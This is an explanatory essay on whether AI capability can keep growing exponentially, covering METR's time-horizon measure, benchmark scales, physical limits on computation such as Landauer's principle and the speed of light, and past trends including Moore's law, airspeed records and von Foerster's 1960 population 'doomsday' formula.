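# Can AI capability grow exponentially forever, and what do venture-capital expectations have to do with the claim?

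## What is being claimed, and what "exponential" means for AI

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the time a quantity takes to double (its doubling time) stays the same however large it gets. People who work on artificial intelligence often describe the progress of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as exponential. If the models' abilities have doubled at a steady pace for several years, they reason, extending the trend shows roughly when the models will match skilled people at long and difficult work. Critics object that no such trend lasts. Many add that AI companies have a financial reason to talk as if this one will, because their investors need years of rapid growth to get a good return.

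In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, published a fairly typical version of the argument in an essay titled "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again". He compared people who dismissed AI progress with people who had dismissed Covid-19 while cases were still few but doubling. His strongest evidence was a graph by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, which first appeared in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). On the graph, the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles at regular intervals. Schrittwieser wrote that a sudden stop after years of such improvement would be "extremely surprising".

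Readers then argued about the essay online, and the two camps mostly did not address each other's arguments. Critics pointed out that Covid stopped growing exponentially once it ran short of people to infect, and that someone in the 1970s could have made the same hopeful extrapolation from the speed of airliners. They also said that the heads of AI companies have to persuade venture capitalists that the steep part of the curve will last longer than it will. Defenders replied that nobody had claimed growth would be permanent, which is impossible, and that one or two more years of the same trend would take the models past human experts in many fields. One defender argued that, from a random point on an S-shaped curve, the curve will most likely continue as it was for at least a short distance. Another reader answered that most of an S-curve is flat, so this argument proves nothing until someone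 knows the curve's dimensions.

An observer who has just watched several years of growth is not at a random point on the curve, which supports the defender's case. But how much growth remains depends on where the ceiling is, and early growth gives very little information about that.

### Three curves that start alike

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that starts out exponential, slows, and levels off at a ceiling. The usual example is the logistic curve, whose percentage growth rate is k × (1 − x/N), where x is the present level, N is the ceiling, and k is the growth rate when x is far below N. At a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still nine-tenths of k. At half the ceiling, it is half of k, and the curve reaches its inflection point, after which the absolute gain in each period also shrinks. Superexponential growth is faster than exponential, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

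All three curves in the table start at 1. The exponential doubles every period. The superexponential doubles in the first period, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The sigmoid is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 and the same k as the exponential.

| Periods elapsed | Exponential | Superexponential | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
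| 2 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 16.0 | 28.8 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 95.6 | 24.4 |

After three periods, the sigmoid is less than 7% below the exponential. By period ten, the exponential has passed 1,000 and the sigmoid is at 91. The superexponential curve doubles at shorter and shorter intervals, so it reaches infinity at period ten. Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic.

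A sigmoid's ceiling has little effect on its early values. Raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 moves the value after three periods from 7.5 to 7.9. AI measurements are far too rough to separate those two figures. In a note on the limits of its own method, METR (2026) puts its historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction. METR's page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives this sensitivity as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve: METR has seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. This is a fair reason to leave the ceiling out of the fit, but it is not evidence that the ceiling is far away. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's measurements and projects a plateau in the near future.

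### Forever, for a long time, or for the next few years

"AI is growing exponentially" can be a claim about the next few years, about one or several decades, or about all future time. People switch between these claims, sometimes within a sentence, and an argument that settles one may not apply to the others.

The endless version of the claim is that the doubling time never lengthens. Past growth cannot prove this, because any finite stretch of data also fits a sigmoid with a high enough ceiling. A proof would have to show that nothing in the world limits the quantity. Hardly anyone in the dispute defends this version. *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve*, a sceptical Axios piece from October 2025, says that every real curve eventually flattens and that the open question is how many doublings remain. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten and the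 fullest reply to the sceptics, agrees in its opening paragraphs that growth eventually flattens, but adds that this need not happen just when someone is analysing the graph.

Anyone who claims that AI capability will grow exponentially for a long period, say ten years or more, has to show that the drivers of that growth (chips, electricity, training data, money and research ideas) can each keep expanding for that long, or that something else can replace any that stops growing. This long-term claim matters most to investors. Venture-capital funds buy shares in young companies and aim to sell them within about ten years. Most of those companies return little, so a fund needs a few very large gains to do well.

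An investor who pays a high price for an AI company may therefore be betting on ten years of growth, while the evidence covers only a few years of doublings. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, presumes that METR's graph has convinced many people of future investment returns as well as of technical progress. This is a guess, unsupported by any survey of readers, but the temptation to draw that conclusion is real. A company's motive to exaggerate how long its growth will last does not show that its forecast is wrong.

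The claim that AI capability will grow exponentially for the next few years needs much less support than the claim that it will do so forever. The steady record so far is some evidence for it, as are the data centres already under construction and the money already committed. The critics' best point here is that progress could continue without staying exponential. A general belief that trends tend to continue would equally support linear growth, with the same absolute gain each year. Past measurements favour exponential growth because, on at least some scales, they have risen by a constant percentage rather than a constant amount.

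Defenders care about the short version because a few doublings can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can do. Suppose a model can do tasks that take a skilled person one hour. Reaching tasks that take a working month, which METR counts as 167 hours, would require 7.4 doublings. That would take a little over four years with a doubling time of seven months, or about two and a half years with a doubling time of four months. The model would still reach month-long tasks if growth stopped completely a year later, but if growth stopped after three doublings, it would only reach eight-hour tasks. Knowing that all exponentials end is therefore almost no help in predicting the next few years. Rapid growth in those years would also be almost no evidence about the decade an investor has in mind.

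Claims of exponential growth also need to specify which quantity is growing. Axios describes an industry that expects growth to accelerate in the technology, in demand for it, and in the supply of chips, power and data, all at once. These can grow at different rates, so claims about capability, spending and revenue each need their own evidence. A company might have to increase its spending exponentially just to keep capability rising linearly, and customers might pay no more for a model that is twice as good on some test.

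### The same progress on different yardsticks

Capability is the hardest of the three to measure because, unlike dollars, it has no natural unit. Researchers have to choose a scale, and that choice largely determines whether AI progress looks exponential.

The most familiar scale is the percentage of correct answers on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks. An exponential is plainly the wrong curve for such a score, because a score above 50% cannot double. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, a critical essay from spring 2026, extends exponential curves that the management professor Ethan Mollick had drawn through four benchmarks. One was GDPval, which measures how often the models' work beats that of human experts. Its curve stood at 87% in early March and had a doubling time of 237 days, so it would pass 100% around 21 April, which is impossible for such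 a score.

These scores can't exceed 100%, so they must flatten even if the models keep improving. The essay is therefore wrong to take their S-shape as evidence that AI improvement itself is slowing. The same results can also be expressed as odds, which have no upper limit. A model that goes from 90% to 99% gains only nine points, but it makes one-tenth as many mistakes, and its odds of a right answer rise from 9:1 to 99:1. If a score follows a logistic curve from 0% to 100%, the odds grow exponentially the whole way.

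METR's time horizon avoids the ceiling because it is measured in hours. It is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's staff pay professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and for most tasks they take the geometric mean of the successful completion times. They then run the AI on the same tasks, fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and find the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

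A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. The AI's even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could divide them up. The tasks are also cleaner than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

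Hours have a true zero and no maximum, so "the horizon doubled" is meaningful. METR plots its results on a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) singles out this straight line as what makes the graph remarkable, since it means a fixed doubling time. The critical essay on benchmarks objects to this scale too, because a longer horizon may partly reflect more computing time rather than smarter use of it. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI runs, but it does not correct for the computing time each attempt uses, so the objection still applies to efficiency.

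The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and works more like an IQ score. It combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, using a method set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI then looks for the values that best fit this formula across all the results:

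expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The index has no maximum, but its zero is arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, so GPT-5 scores 15% higher. If it had chosen 30 and 50, GPT-5 would score 67% higher. Percentage growth and exponential growth in ECI are therefore meaningless. Scores can only be compared by the difference between them, and Epoch AI explains that, in theory, a ten-point difference should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That even spacing depends on the assumed formula, and nobody has an independent measure to check it against.

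The same improvement in AI models can look linear, sigmoid or exponential depending on the scale, so calling it "exponential" is much less informative than it sounds. A hypothetical series of models that gained exactly ten ECI points a year, from 130 to 160, would form a straight line on ECI. Epoch gives the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so the models' expected scores there would follow a sigmoid, rising from about 4% to 25%, then 72%, then 95%. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rule held throughout, the horizon would quadruple every year, so a horizon that started at one hour would reach 64 hours after three years.

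METR's note mentions a good argument that artificial general intelligence, meaning a system able to do any intellectual work that people do, would have an infinite time horizon, since no task would be too long for it. The measured horizon would then eventually have to grow faster than exponentially. Hours of human work would no longer measure such a system, because it would be competent at tasks of every length, but its capability would not need to be infinite. METR also cautions that, at ordinary task lengths, doubling the horizon does not double the share of work a company can hand over, because an AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will then take more labour to fix.

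## Physical limits: why growth without end is impossible

AI capability can't be measured in physical units such as joules or kilograms, so claims about it are hard to test against physics. Claims about computing are easier to test, because every operation takes energy, matter and time, and people can obtain only a limited amount of each. The theoretical case against endless growth therefore starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If compute has to stop growing exponentially, capability can keep growing that way only if each operation contributes more and more to it. Ruling that out requires a separate argument.

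### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least k × T × ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this comes to 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whatever it was before, so two different starting states end up as one. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states, so the difference between them must survive as slightly more disordered motion in the surrounding molecules. Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) explains the principle this way and adds that some operations don't have to release this heat. NOT can in principle avoid it because its input can be recovered from its output, but AND cannot because three of its four possible inputs give the same output. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible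 computing* (2026) cites an experimental verification of the principle reported in 2012 and a high-precision test reported in 2014.

Today's chips use far more energy than this minimum. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on low-energy circuit design, puts the energy of a switching event in CMOS, the technology behind nearly all processors, at about a million times Landauer's limit. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) gives a factor of 100,000.

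Much of that gap will probably never close while chips work the way they do now. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated how efficient such chips could become. They assumed that a transistor must use between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch to hold its bit reliably, that a 4-bit operation needs between 30 and 3,000 switches, and that charging the wires between transistors also takes energy. Sampling these ranges many times gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way. That is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time. They also cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for the energy efficiency of graphics chips. At that pace, a 200-fold gain would take about 21 years.

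### Forty years to use up the Sun

Landauer's limit makes it possible to work out how long compute could keep growing at its recent pace. Start from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training run that outside researchers had estimated by September 2025, and let it grow fivefold every year. Assume that each operation erases exactly one bit, that each erasure costs the Landauer minimum at room temperature, and that one year's training can use everything the Sun emits in that year. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put the Sun's output at 1.2 × 10³⁴ joules a year. Then:

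- The Sun's output pays for 1.2 × 10³⁴ ÷ 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ = 4.2 × 10⁵⁴ operations a year.
- That is 8.4 × 10²⁷ times the starting run.
- Growing by that factor at fivefold a year takes ln(8.4 × 10²⁷) ÷ ln 5 = 40 years.

Most of these assumptions are very generous. Nobody has built anything around the Sun, and a real arithmetic operation erases many bits. But the answer barely depends on them, because a thousandfold error in any one of them moves the date by only 4.3 years. Running the computer at 3 kelvin, about as cold as empty space, would cut the energy needed for each erasure a hundredfold but delay the limit by less than three years. The growth rate matters much more. If compute only doubled each year, the Sun's energy could sustain the growth for 93 years.

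On Earth, waste heat becomes a problem long before that. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that if energy use grew by 15% a year, the heat alone would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. Their date is too early, since they apply a growth rate taken from data centres to the whole world's energy use. By their own figures AI took only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and starting from that share would add at least 28 years. (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, and the paper calls collecting solar power in space the obvious next step.)

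### Total computation and the speed of light

Lloyd derived a limit on computing speed that applies to any machine, however well designed. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can move between distinguishable states at most 2E/πħ times a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Converting a kilogram of matter entirely into energy would allow 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Adding processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then gets a smaller share of the energy. This "ultimate laptop" would look like a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd calculated that if computing power doubled every two years, the rate he used for Moore's law, computers would take about 250 years to get from their level in 2000 to this limit.

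Krauss and Starkman (2004), in *Universal Limits on Computation*, went further and put a ceiling on all future computation. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a certain distance recede faster than light and nobody can ever reach them. Krauss and Starkman imagined sending machines in every direction at nearly the speed of light to turn the matter they met into radiation and beam it home. At most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules would ever arrive. An accelerating universe also has a minimum temperature, which sets the minimum energy needed to process each bit. Dividing the total energy by that minimum gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits that could ever be processed. They concluded that no civilisation could keep Moore's law going for more than 600 years.

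Their ceiling assumes the acceleration comes from a cosmological constant, a fixed energy density of empty space. If the acceleration strengthens over time, the ceiling is lower. If it fades away, their calculation no longer holds, but a simpler argument doesn't depend on cosmology.

Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years a civilisation can have reached at most a sphere with a radius of t light-years. If matter is spread evenly, the resources inside grow with the cube of t, at a yearly rate of 3/t. That is 3% in year 100 and 0.3% in year 1,000. Exponential growth requires the same percentage every year, so even a slow exponential eventually overtakes cubic growth.

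The physicist Colin McInnes called the resulting boundary the "light cage". To sustain a growth rate r, a frontier at distance R must move outwards at rR/3, which reaches the speed of light when R is 3c/r. For growth of 1% a year, that distance is 300 light-years, and McInnes found that a civilisation starting from Earth would reach it after 8,000 years. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) repeats his calculation with a more realistic top speed, which shrinks the cage to 15 light-years but shortens the time to reach it only to 7,000 years.

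For compute that grows fivefold a year, the same formula gives a limiting radius of 1.9 light-years. The nearest star after the Sun is more than four light-years away, so settling other stars could not sustain the present trend. A civilisation that spread that far would also no longer work as a single computer. Olson (2022) calculates in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that if it expanded at more than about a quarter of the speed of light, signals from most of its final volume could never reach home.

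The table shows how long fivefold growth from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take to reach each limit. The limit in the last row covers all future computation, while the others each cover a single year.

| Limit | Operations | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reaching Earth, best CMOS chips (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 × 10⁴⁰ | 20 |
| Sunlight reaching Earth, Landauer minimum | 1.9 × 10⁴⁵ | 27 |
| Sun's whole output, best CMOS chips | 5.6 × 10⁴⁹ | 33 |
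| Sun's whole output, Landauer minimum | 4.2 × 10⁵⁴ | 40 |
| Sun's whole mass as energy, at Lloyd's speed limit | 3.4 × 10⁸⁸ | 88 |
| All future computation (Krauss and Starkman) | 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ | 134 |

### Computing without erasing

The forty-year figure is weak because it assumes that every operation erases a bit. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only reversible steps. The Toffoli gate, for example, passes two of its inputs through unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1, so the inputs can be worked out from the outputs. A reversible computer calculates the answer, copies it out, and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its working memory without erasing anything. In principle, it can avoid almost all of the energy use that Landauer's limit requires for erasing bits. *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning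 in physical neural networks* (2025) notes that the limit also does not directly apply to continuous analogue computation.

According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026), about a dozen research programmes have built test chips that return most of their switching energy to the power supply. But Loss (2026) notes in *Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* that such circuits still move thousands of times k × T of energy at each logic node. Loss proposes, but has not built, a computer that stores each bit in the spin of an electron, and calculates that its energy per gate could fall below Landauer's limit. Reversible circuits also need extra hardware to store their intermediate results. The ones that recycle energy save it by running slower, and the trade-off is roughly one for one by the estimate in *RENESIS*.

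Ho and colleagues leave reversible designs out of their estimate, so the limit they found applies to one kind of chip and may not hold for its successors.

Even so, reversible computing cannot make endless growth possible. Real machines make errors, and erasing each one uses at least the Landauer minimum of energy. Krauss and Starkman, whose earlier debate with the physicist Freeman Dyson is recounted in *The Beginning and the End* (2013), argued that any sophisticated information processing must erase something. This is plausible, though they haven't proved it. The case against endless growth doesn't depend on it, because Lloyd's speed limit also applies to reversible machines. A perfect reversible machine with a fixed supply of energy might run forever, but its maximum speed would stay the same, and exponential growth requires the speed to keep rising. According to the table, eliminating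 erasure and converting the Sun's entire mass into energy for computing would extend growth by another 48 years.

### Growing without using more

The other way to keep growing is to get more from the same resources. Economists have argued over this for years, because economic growth faces a similar problem.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the best-known version of this argument in *This Can't Go On* (2021). He assumes that the world economy grows by 2% a year, which doubles it every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size. Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's. Faster growth would reach this limit sooner. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about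 20 years.

Karnofsky thinks stagnation, collapse and further acceleration are all possible, and he considers stagnation less likely than many people would. Someone can accept his whole argument and still expect growth over the next few decades to be the fastest in history.

The economist Bryan Caplan had already objected to his colleague Robin Hanson's earlier version of the argument. "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote on Econlib (2009). He saw no reason why a shortage of atoms should stop people from getting richer if they were happy with virtual goods. Karnofsky addressed this kind of reply in a follow-up, *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Suppose the best second of someone's life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, and every atom in the galaxy were a person having a year of such seconds. At 2% growth, the economy would reach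 that value in 9,150 years. Another 1,200 years of growth would require each of those years to be about 20 billion times better.

He concedes that this is not a mathematical proof. It relies on the reader finding the conclusion ridiculous, and no physical constant caps value, because value is whatever people are willing to pay for. The atoms argument is therefore weaker than the arguments about compute.

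AI capability means doing particular things well, and many of those things have a best possible result. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, and extra intelligence can't improve on that. Chess has a finite number of positions, so perfect play exists too, though nobody has worked out what it is. Prediction also has limits. In the long run, nobody can call a fair coin correctly more than half the time. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and some error will always remain because the writer could often have chosen a different word.

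*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even a system a thousand times smarter than people couldn't predict complicated systems such as the weather far ahead, because they magnify small differences that nobody has measured. The post also suggests that AI will level off at about the ability of a very intelligent person who knows everything that humans know. That doesn't follow, because although there may well be a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, there is no reason for it to be the one human forecasters have reached. One commenter also expected AI progress to follow a sigmoid, but with a ceiling far above human level.

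How soon these ceilings appear depends on the scale used to measure capability. If errors on 5% of a test's questions are unavoidable, accuracy stops at 95% and the odds of a right answer stop at 19:1, so growth ends on both scales. If every error is avoidable, the odds can keep doubling after accuracy has flattened. Someone defending the claim of endless exponential growth could then keep reporting exponential progress long after users had stopped noticing a difference.

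But on fixed hardware, even the odds cannot double forever. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only a finite number of different programs. On any fixed test, one of them is the best, and once somebody has found it, better programming cannot improve the result. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) describes an earlier stage, when hardware wastes no energy and only better algorithms can lower the energy that a given amount of intelligence needs. Those improvements run out too, because the number of possible programs is finite.

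It gives no useful idea of when, though. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of matter in a one-litre box could register about 10³¹ bits, and the number of programs that would fit is 2 raised to that power. There is also a loophole if capability is defined as the number of different states a memory can be in, which doubles with every added bit. Capability would then grow faster than exponentially even if memory grew only with the cube of time. The philosopher Toby Ord made a related point about economic growth in 2009, which a commenter quotes in the forum discussion of *This Can't Go On*. Ord said physicists conjecture that any region of space has finitely many distinguishable states, but that this alone does not establish the limit Hanson wanted. Closing the loophole requires a cap on the total number of bits, such as Krauss and Starkman's, which depends on the cosmological constant. This is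 an odd definition of capability that nobody in the AI dispute uses. Still, physics limits compute much more firmly than it limits every conceivable measure of capability.

### When the time horizon stops meaning anything

METR's time horizon is a difficult case because it has no maximum, so it can grow without limit even on a finite machine.

A 16-hour horizon that doubles every four months would grow 5,000-fold in 12.3 doublings, or about four years. It would then equal 80,000 hours, the length of a 40-year career at 2,000 hours a year. After 43 doublings, a little over 14 years from the start, it would exceed the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years.

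Neither result breaks a law of physics. But the hours refer to human work, and no one could work on a single task for longer than a career. Teams do carry out projects that take more than 80,000 hours of labour in total, such as designing an aircraft, but the number of hours then depends on how the team divides the work, since independent pieces count as separate short tasks. Within about four years of steady doubling, nobody could measure the horizon any longer, so nobody could check a prediction that it will double forever. That would happen well before fivefold growth in compute reached any of the limits in the table.

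### What is left of the claim

Training compute cannot grow exponentially forever, and this is as certain as the speed-of-light limit. Capability cannot either, if the resources within reach are finite and the scale used to measure it gives any finite machine a finite score. The claim of permanent growth is false even if any one of the estimates above is off by a factor of a million.

In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky reports that some readers didn't care about a limit thousands of years away. AI compute is growing so much faster than the economy that its limits are only decades away, but that is still beyond the coming decade. Ten more years of fivefold annual growth would bring the largest training run to 4.9 × 10³³ FLOP. On chips at the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate for 16-bit operations, such a run would take about 17 exajoules, or less than 3% of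 the energy the world now produces in a year. On H100s, it would take more than five times the world's annual production. The laws of physics therefore permit another decade of this growth only if engineers make chips far more efficient, and shortages of power, chips or money could end it much earlier.

Physical limits only set the latest date by which a trend must end. *The future of growth* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2017), which collects several of these calculations, cautions that engineering and economics will probably stop Moore's law well before physics has to. Landauer's limit and the speed of light therefore don't show that AI progress will slow by 2030. The same argument from physical limits was just as sound in the 1960s, when transistor counts had decades of doubling ahead.

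## The record of earlier exponential trends

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a microchip would go on doubling every year. The growth lasted about fifty years, but it slowed. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, pointed out in his 2017 *MIT Technology Review* article "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions" that the doubling time gradually lengthened from one year to more than two. Doubling every year for fifty years multiplies a number by about 10¹⁵, while doubling every two years multiplies it by about 34 million. Moore's law was therefore not strictly a single exponential, though the growth was still enough to make smartphones commonplace.

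### The curves inside Moore's law

*Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) tracks transistors per square millimetre on the densest chip that Fairchild or Intel offered each year from 1959 to 2013. An exponential whose doubling time lengthens from 17 to 33 months in the early 1970s fits the data roughly. A chain of six S-curves fits better, even after a statistical penalty for its extra parameters. In each S-curve, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly grew for at least three. The later S-curves probably began with new techniques, such as a better way of building the transistor's gate around 1971 and printing with deep-ultraviolet light in the 1990s.

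By their fit, the first wave levelled off at about 18 transistors per square millimetre in the late 1960s, and the sixth at about 10 million. If an engineer in 1968 had correctly seen that the first technique was nearly exhausted and concluded that chips would get little denser, that estimate would have been too low by a factor of more than 500,000.

*The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on genetics and computing, describes long exponential trends in computing as generally the sum of several S-curves. It also cites Rock's law, under which the cost of building a chip factory doubles about every four years, so chipmakers have had to spend more and more to stay on the trend. Today's AI methods will therefore almost certainly reach their limits, but the trend in AI capability will end only if nobody finds and pays for a successor. The six waves don't help predict whether someone will, because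 Burg and Ausubel could identify them only by looking back. Burg and Ausubel also found that miniaturisation had slowed substantially since 2000.

The exponential growth of clock speeds ended much more suddenly. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM showed that if engineers shrink a transistor and lower its voltage by the same factor, its power use falls in proportion to its area. Chips could therefore hold more transistors and run them faster without getting hotter. This "Dennard scaling" broke down around 2005, because transistors leak current even when switched off, and lowering the voltage further made the leakage too great. Clock speeds had risen from under one megahertz in 1971 to more than three gigahertz, and they have not doubled since. Transistor counts kept growing, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip. Whether the exponential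 growth of computing ended around 2005 therefore depends on whether it is measured by clock speed or by transistor count.

### When nobody pays for the next step

Airspeed records also rose through a series of technologies, but that series ended. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander counts three or four generations, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets. Each improved until it neared its limit, and then a faster type replaced it. The American SR-71 spy plane set the last record, about 3,500 km/h, in 1976, with engines that worked partly as ramjets at top speed. Alexander argues that the records stopped because nobody had enough economic reason, or enough help from regulators, to develop anything faster.

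When seeking research funding in the 2000s, Brooks showed sponsors that an iPod costing up to $400 had 10 gigabytes of storage in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. He then extrapolated and asked what people would do with all that memory. He writes that the trend would have produced a 160,000-gigabyte iPod by 2017. The top iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes. His projection assumes that storage doubled every year, but in his own figures it doubled four times in five years, a rate that would have given about 41,000 gigabytes by 2017.

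The comparison is a little unfair because the big iPods used hard disks and iPhones use flash memory, which cost more, but that can't explain a 160-fold gap. Brooks's explanation is that 160 gigabytes already held any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, so hardly anyone would pay for more. Engineers could have kept increasing the storage. The same could happen to AI if customers decide the models are good enough, and a forecast based only on chips and electricity would miss it.

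### A population curve that reached infinity

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of the world's population over the previous two thousand years. Fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment and grows by a higher percentage each year. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, each doubling takes about half the time left before a fixed date. Their best fit was:

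population = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

On the date in the title, the formula divides by zero. They put the uncertainty at five and a half years.

The population trend had a far longer record than any in AI, and the fit had improved with time. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne could have used the evidence of his day to predict the 2026 date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They were partly joking, though. The date was von Foerster's 115th birthday, as Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* points out, and he wanted to make the case for population control.

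World population growth peaked within a few years of publication. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says the picture was correct at the time but immediately stopped being so. Better medicine, sanitation and food had sped up growth by keeping more children alive. Once fewer children died, parents chose to have fewer, as Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) explains. Contraception and city life also lowered the birth rate. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) puts the present birth rate at slightly less than half its 1960 level. About 8.3 billion people are alive in 2026, and the United Nations expects a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084.

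For another thirty years, however, the formula seemed to work. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when the actual population was 5.3 billion. Stuart Umpleby's 1987 paper was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to the historian Alan MacEachern in UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true*, the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and the real population fell behind it only around 1993. For 2020 the formula gives 27 billion, more than three times the true number.

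The formula held up for so long because the real population had moved ahead of its predictions. In 1960 the formula's growth rate was about 1.5% a year, while real growth averaged around 2% over the following decade. The real growth rate stopped rising in the 1960s, but the population's lead took decades to disappear. The growth rate is therefore a better sign that an exponential is ending than the total, which can stay close to the old curve long after growth has slowed.

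The economist Javier Birchenall argues that the mathematics was sound and that the mistake was to treat a temporary stage in human history as a universal law. That seems right. Anyone who asked in 1960 why the population was growing had a good reason to doubt the curve, because death rates cannot keep falling forever.

### Forecasters who expected a plateau too soon

Alexander collects cases of the opposite mistake. For years the International Energy Agency's annual *World Energy Outlook* included projections in which new solar installations soon levelled off. A chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra compares these projections with actual installations, which kept climbing. The world had about 40 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2010 and more than 1,800 at the end of 2024, a doubling roughly every two and a half years.

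The agency describes its projections as scenarios, and its main ones assumed that governments would do little beyond their existing or announced policies. This is a fair defence of the agency, but not of anyone who used the scenarios as forecasts. The scenarios underestimated how much falling prices would increase demand. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of a watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 money, and at $0.82 in 2013. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and the increased production probably helped lower prices further.

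The United Nations made a similar mistake about birth rates. In many countries where rates were falling, its demographers projected that the decline would soon slow or stop. When it didn't, they drew a new curve that flattened out from the lower level. South Korea's rate fell from about 1.24 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023. Alexander thinks its decline may have ended in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's had not.

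The demographers expected a plateau because birth rates in several rich countries had recovered a little after reaching very low levels, but they had little evidence about when it would begin. The forecast of a population peak in 2084 depends on the same kind of assumption. If birth rates keep falling faster than the UN expects, the peak will come sooner and be lower.

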